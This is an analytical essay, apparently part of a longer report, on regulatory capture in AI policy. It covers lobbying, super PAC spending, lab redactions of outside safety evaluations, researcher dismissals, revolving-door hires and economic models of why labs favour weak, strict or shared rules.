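All of this describes early 2024, when no government in the United States, Britain or the EU was enforcing rules for general-purpose AI, so the experts had little to say about enforcement. The EU and several American states have since adopted such rules. Labs now also have large commercial businesses, which removes one of the two reasons to think they would not seek barriers against rivals. The same experts might answer quite differently today.

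The experts interviewed also disagreed about what AI regulation should achieve. In 15 of the 17 interviews, they said it should prevent harm, but altogether they named 14 goals, including innovation, competition and legal certainty. They therefore had no shared standard for judging whether a policy harmed the public.

### Counting capture in the news

Birhane and colleagues looked for influence in published reports instead of asking experts about it. Seven researchers met weekly for ten months to discuss news articles about AI regulation. They used these articles and earlier studies to list 27 mechanisms that they believe enable capture, which they sorted into five groups. The list includes lobbying, private meetings, sponsorship of events, exaggerated claims about products and disregard for existing laws. The team then searched 100 news articles for the mechanisms and counted 249 instances.

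Not all of the 249 cases that Birhane and colleagues found are regulatory capture. Violations and disputed interpretations of existing law were among the most common mechanisms they counted. A company that breaks copyright law while training a model may do serious harm, but it has not changed the law. The researchers also count officials who repeat an industry's arguments, even though an official may have reached the same view independently.

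The choice of articles affected the results a great deal. The researchers drew 25 articles at random from 100 they had collected about corporate influence. They took another 75 from the news agency Reuters, published in three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, each around an international AI summit. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the articles drawn from the researchers' collection but in only 3 per cent of the Reuters articles, or about two of the 75. Neither figure measures how much companies lobby, because a collection of articles about corporate influence will naturally include a lot of lobbying, while a news agency may never report a routine meeting between a lobbyist and an official.

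The Reuters articles were not a random sample of AI news. The researchers started with more than 24,000 search results, kept only those from Reuters, and then chose articles whose titles suggested they were about regulation. They found no mechanism in 11 of the final 75 articles. The average number of mechanisms per article rose from about two in the earlier periods to about three in early 2025, which could mean that companies had become more active. But the last period had only 33 articles, and Reuters may have covered different kinds of stories around the Paris summit.

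The labels also depended on who applied them. Two members of the team read each article separately. Before discussing the articles, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100, at least one in common for another 44, and none in common for 35. Exact agreement is hard with so many mechanisms to choose from, but no overlap in about a third of the articles is a poor result. One reader labelled a partnership between the French AI company Mistral and a German defence start-up as economic coercion of a government, and the other did not. The team then decided that coercion required an explicit threat, and removed the label. They settled other disagreements by discussion too, and dropped labels on which they couldn't agree. This makes the final list more consistent, but another team might have chosen different labels.

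Birhane and colleagues say that they do not try to measure how much capture occurs, and that their results can't show whether the mechanisms affected any rules. They still conclude that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency. They may be right, but that conclusion needs other evidence, such as the investigations of EU lobbying they cite, in which campaigners obtained internal documents.

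Their record of the articles' arguments is more useful. About half of the 100 articles contained at least one argument against regulation or in favour of loosening it. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15. Appeals to the national interest, including warnings about losing an AI race, were also frequent, and 12 articles contained arguments about competitiveness. In eight of those 12, officials adopted the industry's framing. When officials and companies use the same arguments, that is a reason to look for influence, though companies also have good reason to borrow arguments that officials already believe.

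### The evidence companies send to regulators

Public comments show more directly what companies tell officials. When a US federal agency plans a new rule, it generally has to publish a proposal, invite comments from anyone, and consider them before deciding. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner warned in 2010 that well-funded companies could gain an advantage by submitting large volumes of technical information.

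Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for this in AI policy. They collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information from 10 federal agencies. They used a language model to find the sources each comment cited, and checked its performance against about 100 comments they had labelled by hand. They compared different kinds of commenters, adjusting for comment length.

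Businesses cited fewer sources in their comments than any other group except individuals, which is not what one would expect if they were overwhelming officials with technical evidence. The statistical model predicts about four citations in a business comment of typical length and nearly ten in one from a university. Civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations also cited considerably more than businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mainly on websites. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture.

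Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses, and government documents at more than twice the rate. Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labour in which firms describe their own experience and associations make the legal case.

The team had also expected businesses to cite their own work more than others did, as food companies had done in an earlier study of public health consultations. They found no reliable difference between groups. Just 38 of the 779 commenters accounted for 55 per cent of all self-citations, and only 10 of those 38 were businesses, while 13 were civil society groups. Preprints, which have not yet passed peer review, made up 64 per cent of businesses' self-citations, compared with 38.5 per cent of universities'. The business figure is based on only 117 citations, and Tran and colleagues present it as something to study further.

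These results cast real doubt on the claim that companies overwhelm agencies with evidence, but less than they first seem to. Tran and colleagues excluded mass campaigns of near-identical comments and all extra attachments, so they left out some of the volume that might overload an agency. They excluded the campaigns because earlier research had found that such campaigns have little effect on final rules. The business category also covers firms of every kind, so it doesn't isolate the few labs that know most about frontier AI.

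More importantly, a citation refers to evidence that exists elsewhere, while a lab's main advantage is what it has not published. A lab that wanted to keep bad test results from officials would have nothing to cite, and its comment would look just like the short, lightly sourced ones that Tran and colleagues found. The study is therefore evidence against information overload but provides almost no evidence about selective disclosure. It also covers only comments, a channel open to everyone, and companies can make their case in private meetings too.

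The study also doesn't show which comments influenced regulation. Many of the 40 proposals and requests have not led to a regulation, so Tran and colleagues could not compare the comments with the results. Studies of other fields disagree about how much influence comments have. Some found that businesses have more influence on final rules than other commenters. A study of 854 federal rules, which Tran and colleagues also discuss, found that when agencies cited comments, they left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time. Its author thinks that agencies often cite comments to protect a rule in court.

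### Safety as a reason not to regulate

Companies can also influence policy through the safety measures they adopt. Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that measures presented as protecting the public can also weaken regulation. They borrow a distinction that the law professor Tim Wu drew in 2003, in writing about file-sharing networks, between technical designs that help a company avoid an existing law and efforts that help to change the law.

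Their examples of avoidance mostly concern privacy. Federated learning trains a model on users' own devices, so the company never gathers the data in one place. This can protect users, but it may also take the company outside laws that apply to those who collect or hold personal data. When the EU was consulting on its AI Act in 2021, Google argued for giving priority to such techniques, and added that the techniques would make it hard to show compliance with the draft's rules on datasets or to give authorities direct access to the data. Both points could be true, in which case regulators would have to choose between more privacy and better oversight.

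Yew and Judge's main example of an effort to change future law is voluntary safety testing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework that commits them to extra safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a certain level of ability. Yew and Judge worry that these frameworks make companies look like the natural authorities on safety and lead governments to settle for self-regulation. They compare this to backburning, in which firefighters burn a strip of land so that an approaching fire has no fuel.

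The companies' statements give this some support. In 2024 Amodei wrote in response to SB 1047, a California bill on advanced AI, that the immaturity of AI testing "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had told the US government in 2023 that testing practices were "nascent" and that the government should help them mature. Yet the 2025 version of Anthropic's framework describes test results as providing "strong evidence" about what a model can do. If such tests can justify a company's decision to release a model, they might seem good enough to write into law.

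Someone who sincerely wanted good safety law could still ask legislators to wait, or to set goals without prescribing particular tests. A company can revise its own framework within weeks of finding that a test doesn't work, while a legislature may need years to amend a statute. Amodei's later call for mandatory outside testing fits this explanation, though it could also reflect a change in Anthropic's commercial position. A company's test can catch dangerous models and also persuade legislators that no law is necessary, so Yew and Judge can make their argument without claiming that the companies' safety measures fail to protect people.

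The counterfactual test is hard to apply here as well. Google asked the EU to exempt open-source software from the AI Act, and the final law exempted much of it. But many people outside Google also value open-source software, and legislators might have included the exemption anyway. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, contrasts the voluntary testing agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI signed with the US government in August 2024 with the opposition of large parts of the technology industry to SB 1047, which it describes as a narrow bill. This shows that companies as a group were more willing to cooperate when they could withdraw, but not that the agreements weakened support for the bill.

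Another common argument is that regulation itself is the danger. Experts told Wei and colleagues that company representatives regularly claimed the United States had to avoid regulating general-purpose AI to win an arms race with China. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the underlying belief that a country becomes safer by removing safety rules so that it can lead in AI. He accepts that AI raises real national security problems but argues that a race without safeguards endangers every country in it.

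The argument about a race matters particularly for international coordination. An objection to the cost of a safety test may disappear once every country requires the test, since nobody would then fall behind, but someone who believes that safety depends on staying ahead may reject even a shared rule because it would slow the leader down. However, officials may hold this belief without any company having persuaded them.

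### Anthropic's redactions

Two episodes in 2026 show how much control labs have over information about their own safety. The evidence doesn't show that either episode led a government to change a rule.

The first concerns METR, a nonprofit in California that tests frontier models. Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing, staffing and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models for the work. METR's staff concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They were quite uncertain,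 and would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The public can read this conclusion but not most of the evidence for it. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

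That reason is hard to dismiss. If certain research methods speed up AI development, publishing them could intensify the race that safety advocates want to slow. But the methods are also trade secrets, which Anthropic would want to keep from competitors even if it didn't care about safety. Both motives lead to the same redactions, so readers can't tell from the redactions which motive mattered more.

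The agreement allowed METR to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended heavily on the missing material. METR could also share its main conclusions about risk freely. An outside official who learns of a redaction, like one who knows which labs have run a test, still can't see the evidence but knows that it exists and can ask for it, perhaps in confidence. If METR had not been able to disclose the redactions, readers might have assumed that the published evidence was complete.

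A separate dispute, recounted in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), concerned Anthropic's own risk report of August 2026. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, which METR could read, the company put its central estimate just below two. It added that this was more likely too high than too low, but that a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but someone who read only that version could easily have imagined a figure such as 1.3.

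The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy contains an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its models in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models.

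Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily, and METR has used it to criticise the company more than once. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that was too small and too vaguely worded. Anthropic would probably not have kept inviting METR back if it wanted only praise. The terms of access can also vary. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed several companies together, the companies had no right to approve the industry-wide publication. But all these arrangements depend on the companies' consent, and a lab that refused access would not have had to explain any redactions.

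An official who wanted to regulate how AI speeds up its own development, as Hickenlooper has proposed, would need the evidence that METR saw. If the official has only the public versions, Anthropic decides how much of that evidence can inform the law. Anthropic might answer that legislators can pass a law requiring it to disclose more.

### OpenAI's dismissals

The other episode concerns the people who pass information on. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

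The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. Any company that lets outsiders examine its models needs rules about what staff may tell them, and an employee can break such a rule while trying to make an assessment more accurate. A company can also enforce a reasonable rule more strictly against people whose messages embarrass it. Comparing what the researchers sent METR with what the rules allowed would help to distinguish these possibilities, as would knowing how OpenAI had treated other employees who shared similar information.

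The dismissals could affect what outsiders learn even if OpenAI's account is correct. An evaluator depends on employees to explain which results matter and where else to look. Employees who have seen three colleagues lose their jobs may answer only the questions they are asked. Outsiders can't easily measure this effect, because they don't know what employees have decided not to mention.

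## Influence through money, elections and jobs

A legislator can understand a safety test and still vote against requiring it to please a donor, avoid a hostile election campaign or keep the chance of a job at an AI lab. American disclosure laws make much of the spending on lobbying and elections public, so the amounts are fairly easy to count, but it is much harder to establish whether the money changed a rule.

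### How spending could change a vote

Suppose a legislature is about to vote on the compulsory cyberattack test, and a company wants the test to fail.

The company could spend money to get access to legislators. Legislators have little time, and a donor who gets half an hour with one can make a case that the test's supporters may never have a chance to answer. To show that money bought the meeting, one would have to compare how legislators treat donors and similar people who haven't donated. One would also have to compare the votes of legislators who held such meetings with those of similar legislators who didn't, to show that the meeting affected the vote.

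The company could also help elect candidates who already oppose the test. This would change the legislature's membership without changing any legislator's mind. Evidence of this would have to come from races that were close enough for money to decide and in which the candidates disagreed about the test.

The company could also publicly attack one supporter of the test, so that others keep quiet. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes how the cryptocurrency industry did this through the group Fairshake, which built up a huge fund, used it against candidates who wanted stricter rules and gave money to allies in both parties. It would be evidence of deterrence if legislators dropped their support after seeing a colleague attacked, even though nobody had spent anything in their own races. These cases don't appear in spending records, because a legislator who gives in never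 faces the adverts. Kalla and Broockman's *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* compares this mistake, judging influence by spending alone, to police deciding that guns hardly matter in robberies because robbers seldom fire them.

Officials may also go easy on a lab because they hope to work there, even if the lab has never mentioned a job. If so, officials who later join the industry would be more lenient towards it than their colleagues, especially in the months before they leave government.

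Simply comparing the votes of legislators who receive money with the votes of those who don't can overstate or understate the money's effect. Suppose that, without any money from the company, 60 of 100 legislators would vote against the test and 40 would vote for it. The company gives money to 50 of the 60 opponents to help them stay in office. All 50 recipients vote against the test, compared with only 10 of the other 50 legislators, so the money looks very effective although it didn't change any votes. Now suppose the company instead gives money to 20 of the 40 supporters and wins over 10 of them. Half of the recipients vote against the test, compared with 60 of the other 80 legislators, so the money seems to have backfired although it changed 10 votes in the company's favor.

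Kalla and Broockman cite a survey of campaign finance research in which more than three-quarters of the evidence was inconclusive or showed the opposite of the expected effect.

### Evidence on donors, lobbyists and charities

Kalla and Broockman avoided the problem by running an experiment. In the summer of 2013 the campaign group CREDO Action asked 191 members of the House of Representatives, all from one party, for meetings about a bill to ban a chemical. In each district, about a dozen of the group's members who had donated to political campaigns agreed to attend. The group's emails to 64 randomly chosen offices described the visitors as donors, and its emails to the other 127 described them as constituents.

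Of the 64 offices that knew about the donations, eight (12.5 per cent) arranged a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff, the most senior aide. Only three of the other 127 offices (2.4 per cent) did. A gap this large would rarely arise by chance, but with so few meetings its true size is uncertain. The donations affected whom the visitors met but did not make a meeting of some kind more likely, since 52 per cent of requests to offices that knew about them succeeded, compared with 57 per cent of the others. The emails did not even state that the visitors had given money to the politician in question.

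The experiment provides almost no evidence about votes. Congress never voted on the bill, and only nine members cosponsored it during the study, with the same proportion in each group. A large AI company may have less to gain from donations than a dozen local activists, because its lobbyists can probably get a meeting without donating.

In *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez ran an experiment on how municipalities in five states handled freedom of information requests, and found no evidence that political donors had greater access. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Kalla and Broockman's result, because officials have a legal duty to answer such requests, whereas a member of Congress can refuse a meeting for any reason.

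Some of the best evidence on the revolving door comes from the incomes of Washington lobbyists. People with experience in the federal government generated 56 per cent of lobbying firms' revenue between 1998 and 2008. Clients may pay them for their connections, or for their ability and knowledge of how government works. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) separates these explanations by studying lobbyists who had once worked for a member of Congress. When the politician leaves Congress, the lobbyist loses a connection to someone in power but keeps their ability and knowledge. The paper compares 233 lobbyists who lost a connection this way with lobbyists whose former employers, from the same party and chamber, were still in office.

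Blanes i Vidal and colleagues found that lobbyists who had worked for a senator generated 24 per cent less revenue on average after that senator left office, a drop of about $182,000 a year for a typical lobbyist. The drop came within six months and lasted. It was larger when the senator had sat on a powerful committee. For former staff of House members, they found no clear effect overall, but a substantial drop when the member had served on the committee that writes tax law.

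Clients evidently pay for a link to a powerful politician, but that doesn't prove they get anything for it, since they might overrate what it can do. About three-quarters of the revenue remained after the senator left, so skill, knowledge and other contacts seem to be worth much more than the one connection.

Companies can also pay for support that officials do not recognise as theirs. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021), in *Hall of Mirrors*, matched gifts from the charitable foundations of large American companies with comments on proposed federal rules between 2003 and 2016. Their data covered 892 companies and about 11,000 nonprofits that had both received a gift and commented at least once. They found three patterns:

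- A nonprofit was 76 per cent more likely to comment on the same rule as a company if the company had given it money in the year before. The comparison allowed for the possibility that some companies and nonprofits are always interested in the same subjects.
- The nonprofit's comment was closer in content to the company's than other nonprofits' comments were. The two were not just using the same words to disagree.
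- When a recent recipient had commented too, the agency's explanation of its final rule was closer to what the company had written.

Bertrand and colleagues offer two explanations. Nonprofits may change their views for money, or companies may fund nonprofits that already agree with them, like the company in the earlier example that funds only researchers who oppose a test. They doubt that companies could time their gifts precisely enough for the second explanation to account for all the results, but they cannot rule it out. Even if the second explanation is correct, an agency that doesn't know about the gift will think it has heard from two independent parties. The third pattern concerns the agency's explanation of its rule, not the binding text, so it may show only that the company got more attention.

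Gifts of this kind could hide some of the companies' influence in the comments on AI rules that Tran and colleagues analysed, because a nonprofit that depends on a company's money still looks like part of civil society. In *Tax-Exempt Lobbying*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2020) estimated that 6.3 per cent of corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated, an amount 2.5 times what companies' political action committees give each year.

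### Lobbying in Washington in 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. This was 23 per cent more than in the previous quarter and 61 per cent more than a year earlier. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

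Only part of this spending concerns the safety of frontier AI. Companies disclose which subjects they lobby on, but not how much they spend on each. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that OpenAI's subjects in the second quarter included copyright, cloud computing, cybersecurity and privacy, and that Meta's included online child safety and energy infrastructure.

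Strict proposals may be driving the increase in lobbying spending, because a company that sees more bills coming will hire more lobbyists. Members of Congress have introduced at least 99 AI-related bills in the current Congress, and about half of them aim to reduce harms. A company would also lobby more if it were losing, so the increase does not show that lobbying is weakening the rules.

Some of the lobbying comes from AI companies' opponents. Bloomberg Government found that the Recording Industry Association of America paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, about as much as Nvidia did, and that an association of songwriters and music publishers paid them more than Anthropic did. These groups worry mainly about copyright, so they may counter the AI companies in a debate about training data but have little reason to spend money lobbying on cyberattack tests.

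### The two political networks

*The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (Campaign Legal Center, 2026) reports that AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to political groups affiliated with the industry by late September 2026. The Campaign Legal Center, which wants stricter limits on election spending, argues that corporations tend to get the policies they pay for. The total is hard to use as evidence of this because it combines money from donors who want opposite things.

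Most election spending by AI groups comes from two networks of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they act independently of candidates. Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, as Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors. The group supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws.

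Public First started a few months later to oppose it, and wants stronger safeguards. Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic has also given millions of dollars to Public First Action, an associated nonprofit, on the condition that it does not spend the money on elections. But if the nonprofit covers its other costs with Anthropic's money, it may have more left over from other donors for campaigning.

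Public First puts money behind AI regulation, so the head of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, a nonprofit, was wrong to tell the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

### The campaign against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who co-authored the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI law, ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge, using federal election records, put the total slightly lower, at $21.3 million, which was about 42 per cent of the two networks' spending on primaries. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

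Bores lost, as Leading the Future wanted, but the group may not have caused his defeat. The network supporting him spent nearly twice as much, so if adverts decided the race, Leading the Future's must have been far more effective. Voters may have preferred Lasher for reasons unrelated to AI.

Even if Leading the Future's money defeated Bores, it may not have changed how the district's representative will vote on AI. Congress lost a potential member who had already helped write a frontier AI law. That could matter, because a knowledgeable member can draft bills and notice weaknesses in other people's, but the effect is much smaller than that of replacing a supporter of regulation with an opponent.

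The race might have had more effect on other politicians. According to Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026), one aim of the groups that OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz support is to punish lawmakers who promote state AI rules. A state legislator considering an AI bill now knows that it could bring $8 million of hostile advertising in a later race for Congress, but also $15 million of support. One could test which mattered more to legislators by comparing the AI bills they sponsored before and after June 2026, and checking whether those planning to run for Congress became more cautious than the rest.

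### The November 2026 elections

AI super PACs spent $79 million over the election cycle, most of it before November, as Sataua reported in Fortune's *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (2026). Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mainly on safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

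Spending on safe seats can make a political group look more powerful than it is. Fairshake announced that its side had won 86 of the 93 races in which it spent money. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) separated the races by how close they were. Fairshake won all 74 in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost. Money given to a certain winner can't affect who gets elected, but it might help the donor get a meeting afterwards, which would fit Kalla and Broockman's result.

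White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted twelve competitive races that had a result by 4 November. Cryptocurrency and AI groups, taken together, were on the losing side in nine of them. They had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of these races and $28.3 million on the winning side. Most of this was cryptocurrency money, so the figures are weak evidence about AI groups alone.

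The Democrats won both houses of Congress, and most Republicans whom either AI network supported in the closest races lost. A candidate's party seems to have mattered more than which network paid for the adverts. Public First nevertheless called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". The losses don't prove that the money had no effect, because Graham might have lost by more without it.

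Public anger about AI may also have made the industry's money less useful. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that opposition to data centres helped shape important races. On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Stigler's theory depends on voters losing too little from a policy to pay attention to it. That is no longer true of people who blame a data centre for their electricity bills, but it may still be true of most people when the policy concerns how a lab tests its models. Industry money could therefore fail to elect a candidate in a campaign about data centres and still influence a technical amendment that few voters hear about.

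In October, Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working. White thinks much of the cryptocurrency groups' power in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of them, and that their losses have weakened it. Leading the Future probably has the same problem. But it still has just over $20 million, and a legislator in a marginal seat might not want to test whether its adverts work.

### Jobs and shares after government

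Former officials from the United States, Britain and France have taken jobs or shares in AI companies. Fortune reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had hired Dan Driscoll, a former US Secretary of the Army, two months after he resigned, and described the hire as part of the company's move towards defence work. The Army buys technology but does not regulate AI labs, so the obvious concern is about contracts rather than safety rules.

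Rishi Sunak, who hosted the Bletchley summit as British prime minister and set up what is now the AI Security Institute, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, which vetted former ministers' jobs at the time, told him not to lobby the British government for either company until two years after he left office. Sunak said he would give the pay to charity.

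Birhane and colleagues note that Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, became an adviser to Mistral and one of its shareholders. Unlike a salary, his shares could rise or fall in value with any rule that affects the company, even one he never discusses with anyone.

The results of Blanes i Vidal and colleagues suggest that these connections would be worth most while the former official's allies hold power. Sunak's party lost office in 2024, which suggests that the two companies value his judgement or his contacts abroad more than any influence over current British ministers. Driscoll and Cédric O both took their new roles while the presidents they had served under were still in office.

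None of this shows that the three men favoured AI companies while in government. Sunak's institute tests the labs' models, which does little for a company that wants no oversight, although a lab might welcome testing that remains voluntary.

### When companies pay for opposite sides

When rival companies pay for opposite campaigns, the difference between the amounts does not measure their net influence. Public First spent $15 million in support of Bores and Leading the Future spent $8.1 million in opposition, but Bores lost. Money also buys different things for each side. One network might pay for adverts while the other pays for meetings, or a legislator could see both sides on television but hear only one in private.

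Officials can still benefit from the rivalry. If Leading the Future tells a senator that a testing rule would ruin small companies, Public First has the money and the motive to check that claim. The senator can't count on this where the two networks' donors agree. Suppose a bill would make every lab pay into a fund for victims of AI accidents. Donors to both networks own stakes in labs that would have to pay, so both networks might be unwilling to defend the bill, even if it would benefit the public.

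Public First's money is industry influence too, so a strict law that it helped to pass could still turn out to be entry-barrier capture.

Votes in the next Congress could provide better evidence than the election results. If a bill to override state AI laws comes to a vote, researchers could compare the votes of members Leading the Future supported with those of similar members it did not. They would need a record of each member's views before the spending, since the network may have chosen people who already agreed with it.

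## What AI companies gain from weak, strict or shared rules

The industry's donors back opposite sides in elections partly because a safety rule can cost one company money and make money for another. A lab may profit from having no rule, from a rule that drives out a weaker rival, or from a rule that holds back every lab. The same lab can want each of these at different times.

### Weak rules save money and time

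Suppose a lab has a finished model that will add $50 million a month to its profit, and a new law requires an outside test that costs $5 million and takes two months. If the lab has to wait for the result before releasing the model, it loses $105 million, $100 million of it from the delay. If the test can be done while the lab is still preparing the release, it loses only $5 million. The lab therefore has far more reason to lobby over the timing of the test than over its price.

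The loss also depends on rivals. Customers may simply buy the model two months later if they have no alternative, but they may switch permanently if a rival outside the law's reach already sells something similar. In that case, competition does make a lab keener to fight the rule.

Companies that oppose new rules often argue that the market already protects the public. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, thinks people will refuse to use AI agents that don't do what they ask, which gives labs "a strong natural incentive" to fix them. He also points to legal liability, according to Kitson's *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls* (2026). Market pressure works for harms that customers notice. Someone whose agent deletes their files will look for a better one, but someone who uses a model to design a pathogen may have no reason to switch. Liability does cover harm to other people, but a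 company can't pay out more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit stops growing once the damage exceeds the company's value.

### Strict rules can pay when they remove a rival

Suppose a leading lab earns 100 a year and a smaller rival earns 20. A new rule costs each lab 25 a year. The rival would lose 5 a year by staying in business, so it leaves. The leader now earns 75 plus whatever the rival's exit brings, so it gains only if the exit brings more than 25. Taking over the rival's entire profit of 20 would bring the leader to only 95, so it would also have to raise its prices or benefit in some other way from weaker competition.

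If both labs had earned 100, both could pay the 25 and neither would leave. Each would end up with 75. A costly rule is therefore a poor way to drive out a rival of the same size.

A rule costs the leader less if it already does most of what the rule requires. If it already spends 20 of the 25 by choice, the rule adds only 5, and the leader comes out ahead if the rival's exit brings in more than that. Anthropic may be in this position. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) promised to give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access to the company, and asked governments to make other labs do the same. Such a law would add little to Anthropic's costs, but a company that simply believed in the practice would also ask for it.

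A lab might also support a rule to avoid a worse one. If it expects a law that would cost it 40, it may campaign for one that costs 25. It will then appear to favor regulation, although it would prefer no law at all.

A lab that wants a strict rule because it would profit from it can find allies among safety campaigners. In economist Bruce Yandle's story of the bootleggers and Baptists, both groups support laws that close liquor stores on Sundays. They need not speak to each other, and they disagree about enforcement, since the Baptists also want the bootleggers arrested. Similarly, a safety campaigner and a leading lab could both support a licensing law, but the lab might change its mind if the regulator refused it a licence.

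The R Street Institute accepts that such alliances need not be cynical, because people in an industry may share the campaigners' fears. It argues that fierce competition gives labs a strong motive to seek protection. By its account, the technical lead has passed between five or six companies, with another ten close behind, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80 per cent since 2023. Labs might therefore want protection, but this doesn't show that safety rules would provide it. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon can afford almost any test, so a testing law would not protect Anthropic or OpenAI from their richest competitors.

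### Rules that bind somebody else

A lab can also gain from rules that apply to its customers. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a lab that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist company that adapts it, for instance for medical screening. Both can invest in safety, and they share the revenue.

In the simplest version of the model, revenue depends only on safety. Suppose each unit of safety earns 2, which the lab and the specialist split equally, and each company pays the square of the amount of safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.5, so the product reaches a safety level of 1 and each company makes a profit of 0.75. If a law then requires the specialist to ensure a level of at least 0.9, which the product already exceeds, the lab can stop investing because the specialist has to reach 0.9 anyway. Safety falls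 to 0.9, the lab's profit rises to 0.9 and the specialist's falls to 0.09.

A stricter law that binds both companies can do better. If the lab must reach 0.75 and the specialist must bring the product up to 1.5, each makes about 0.94. Each company was willing to invest more if the other did too, and the law guarantees that both will. This result depends on customers paying for safety, so it does not apply to dangers that fall on other people. But the example shows that a lab may support a strict rule without wanting to harm a rival, and that a weak rule for app developers may suit the lab best.

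### Shared rules can end a race

Two labs that compete directly may also want a rule that restrains them both. Suppose each can develop its models carefully or fast, with these results:

| | Lab B is careful | Lab B is fast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Lab A is careful** | 6 each | A gets 1, B gets 8 |
| **Lab A is fast** | A gets 8, B gets 1 | 3 each |

If B is careful, A gets 8 by going fast and only 6 by being careful. If B is fast, A gets 3 by going fast and only 1 by being careful. A therefore goes fast whatever it expects from B. B reasons the same way, so both go fast and get 3 each, when they could have had 6 each by being careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A fine of more than 2 for going fast would solve it, but a promise to be careful would not, since either lab could gain 2 by breaking its word.

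Each lab therefore prefers a binding common rule to the race, but it would prefer even more to be exempt from that rule, which would give it a payoff of 8. A lab may sincerely support a common rule in public while lobbying in private for a loophole, but if every lab gets a loophole, they will all be racing again.

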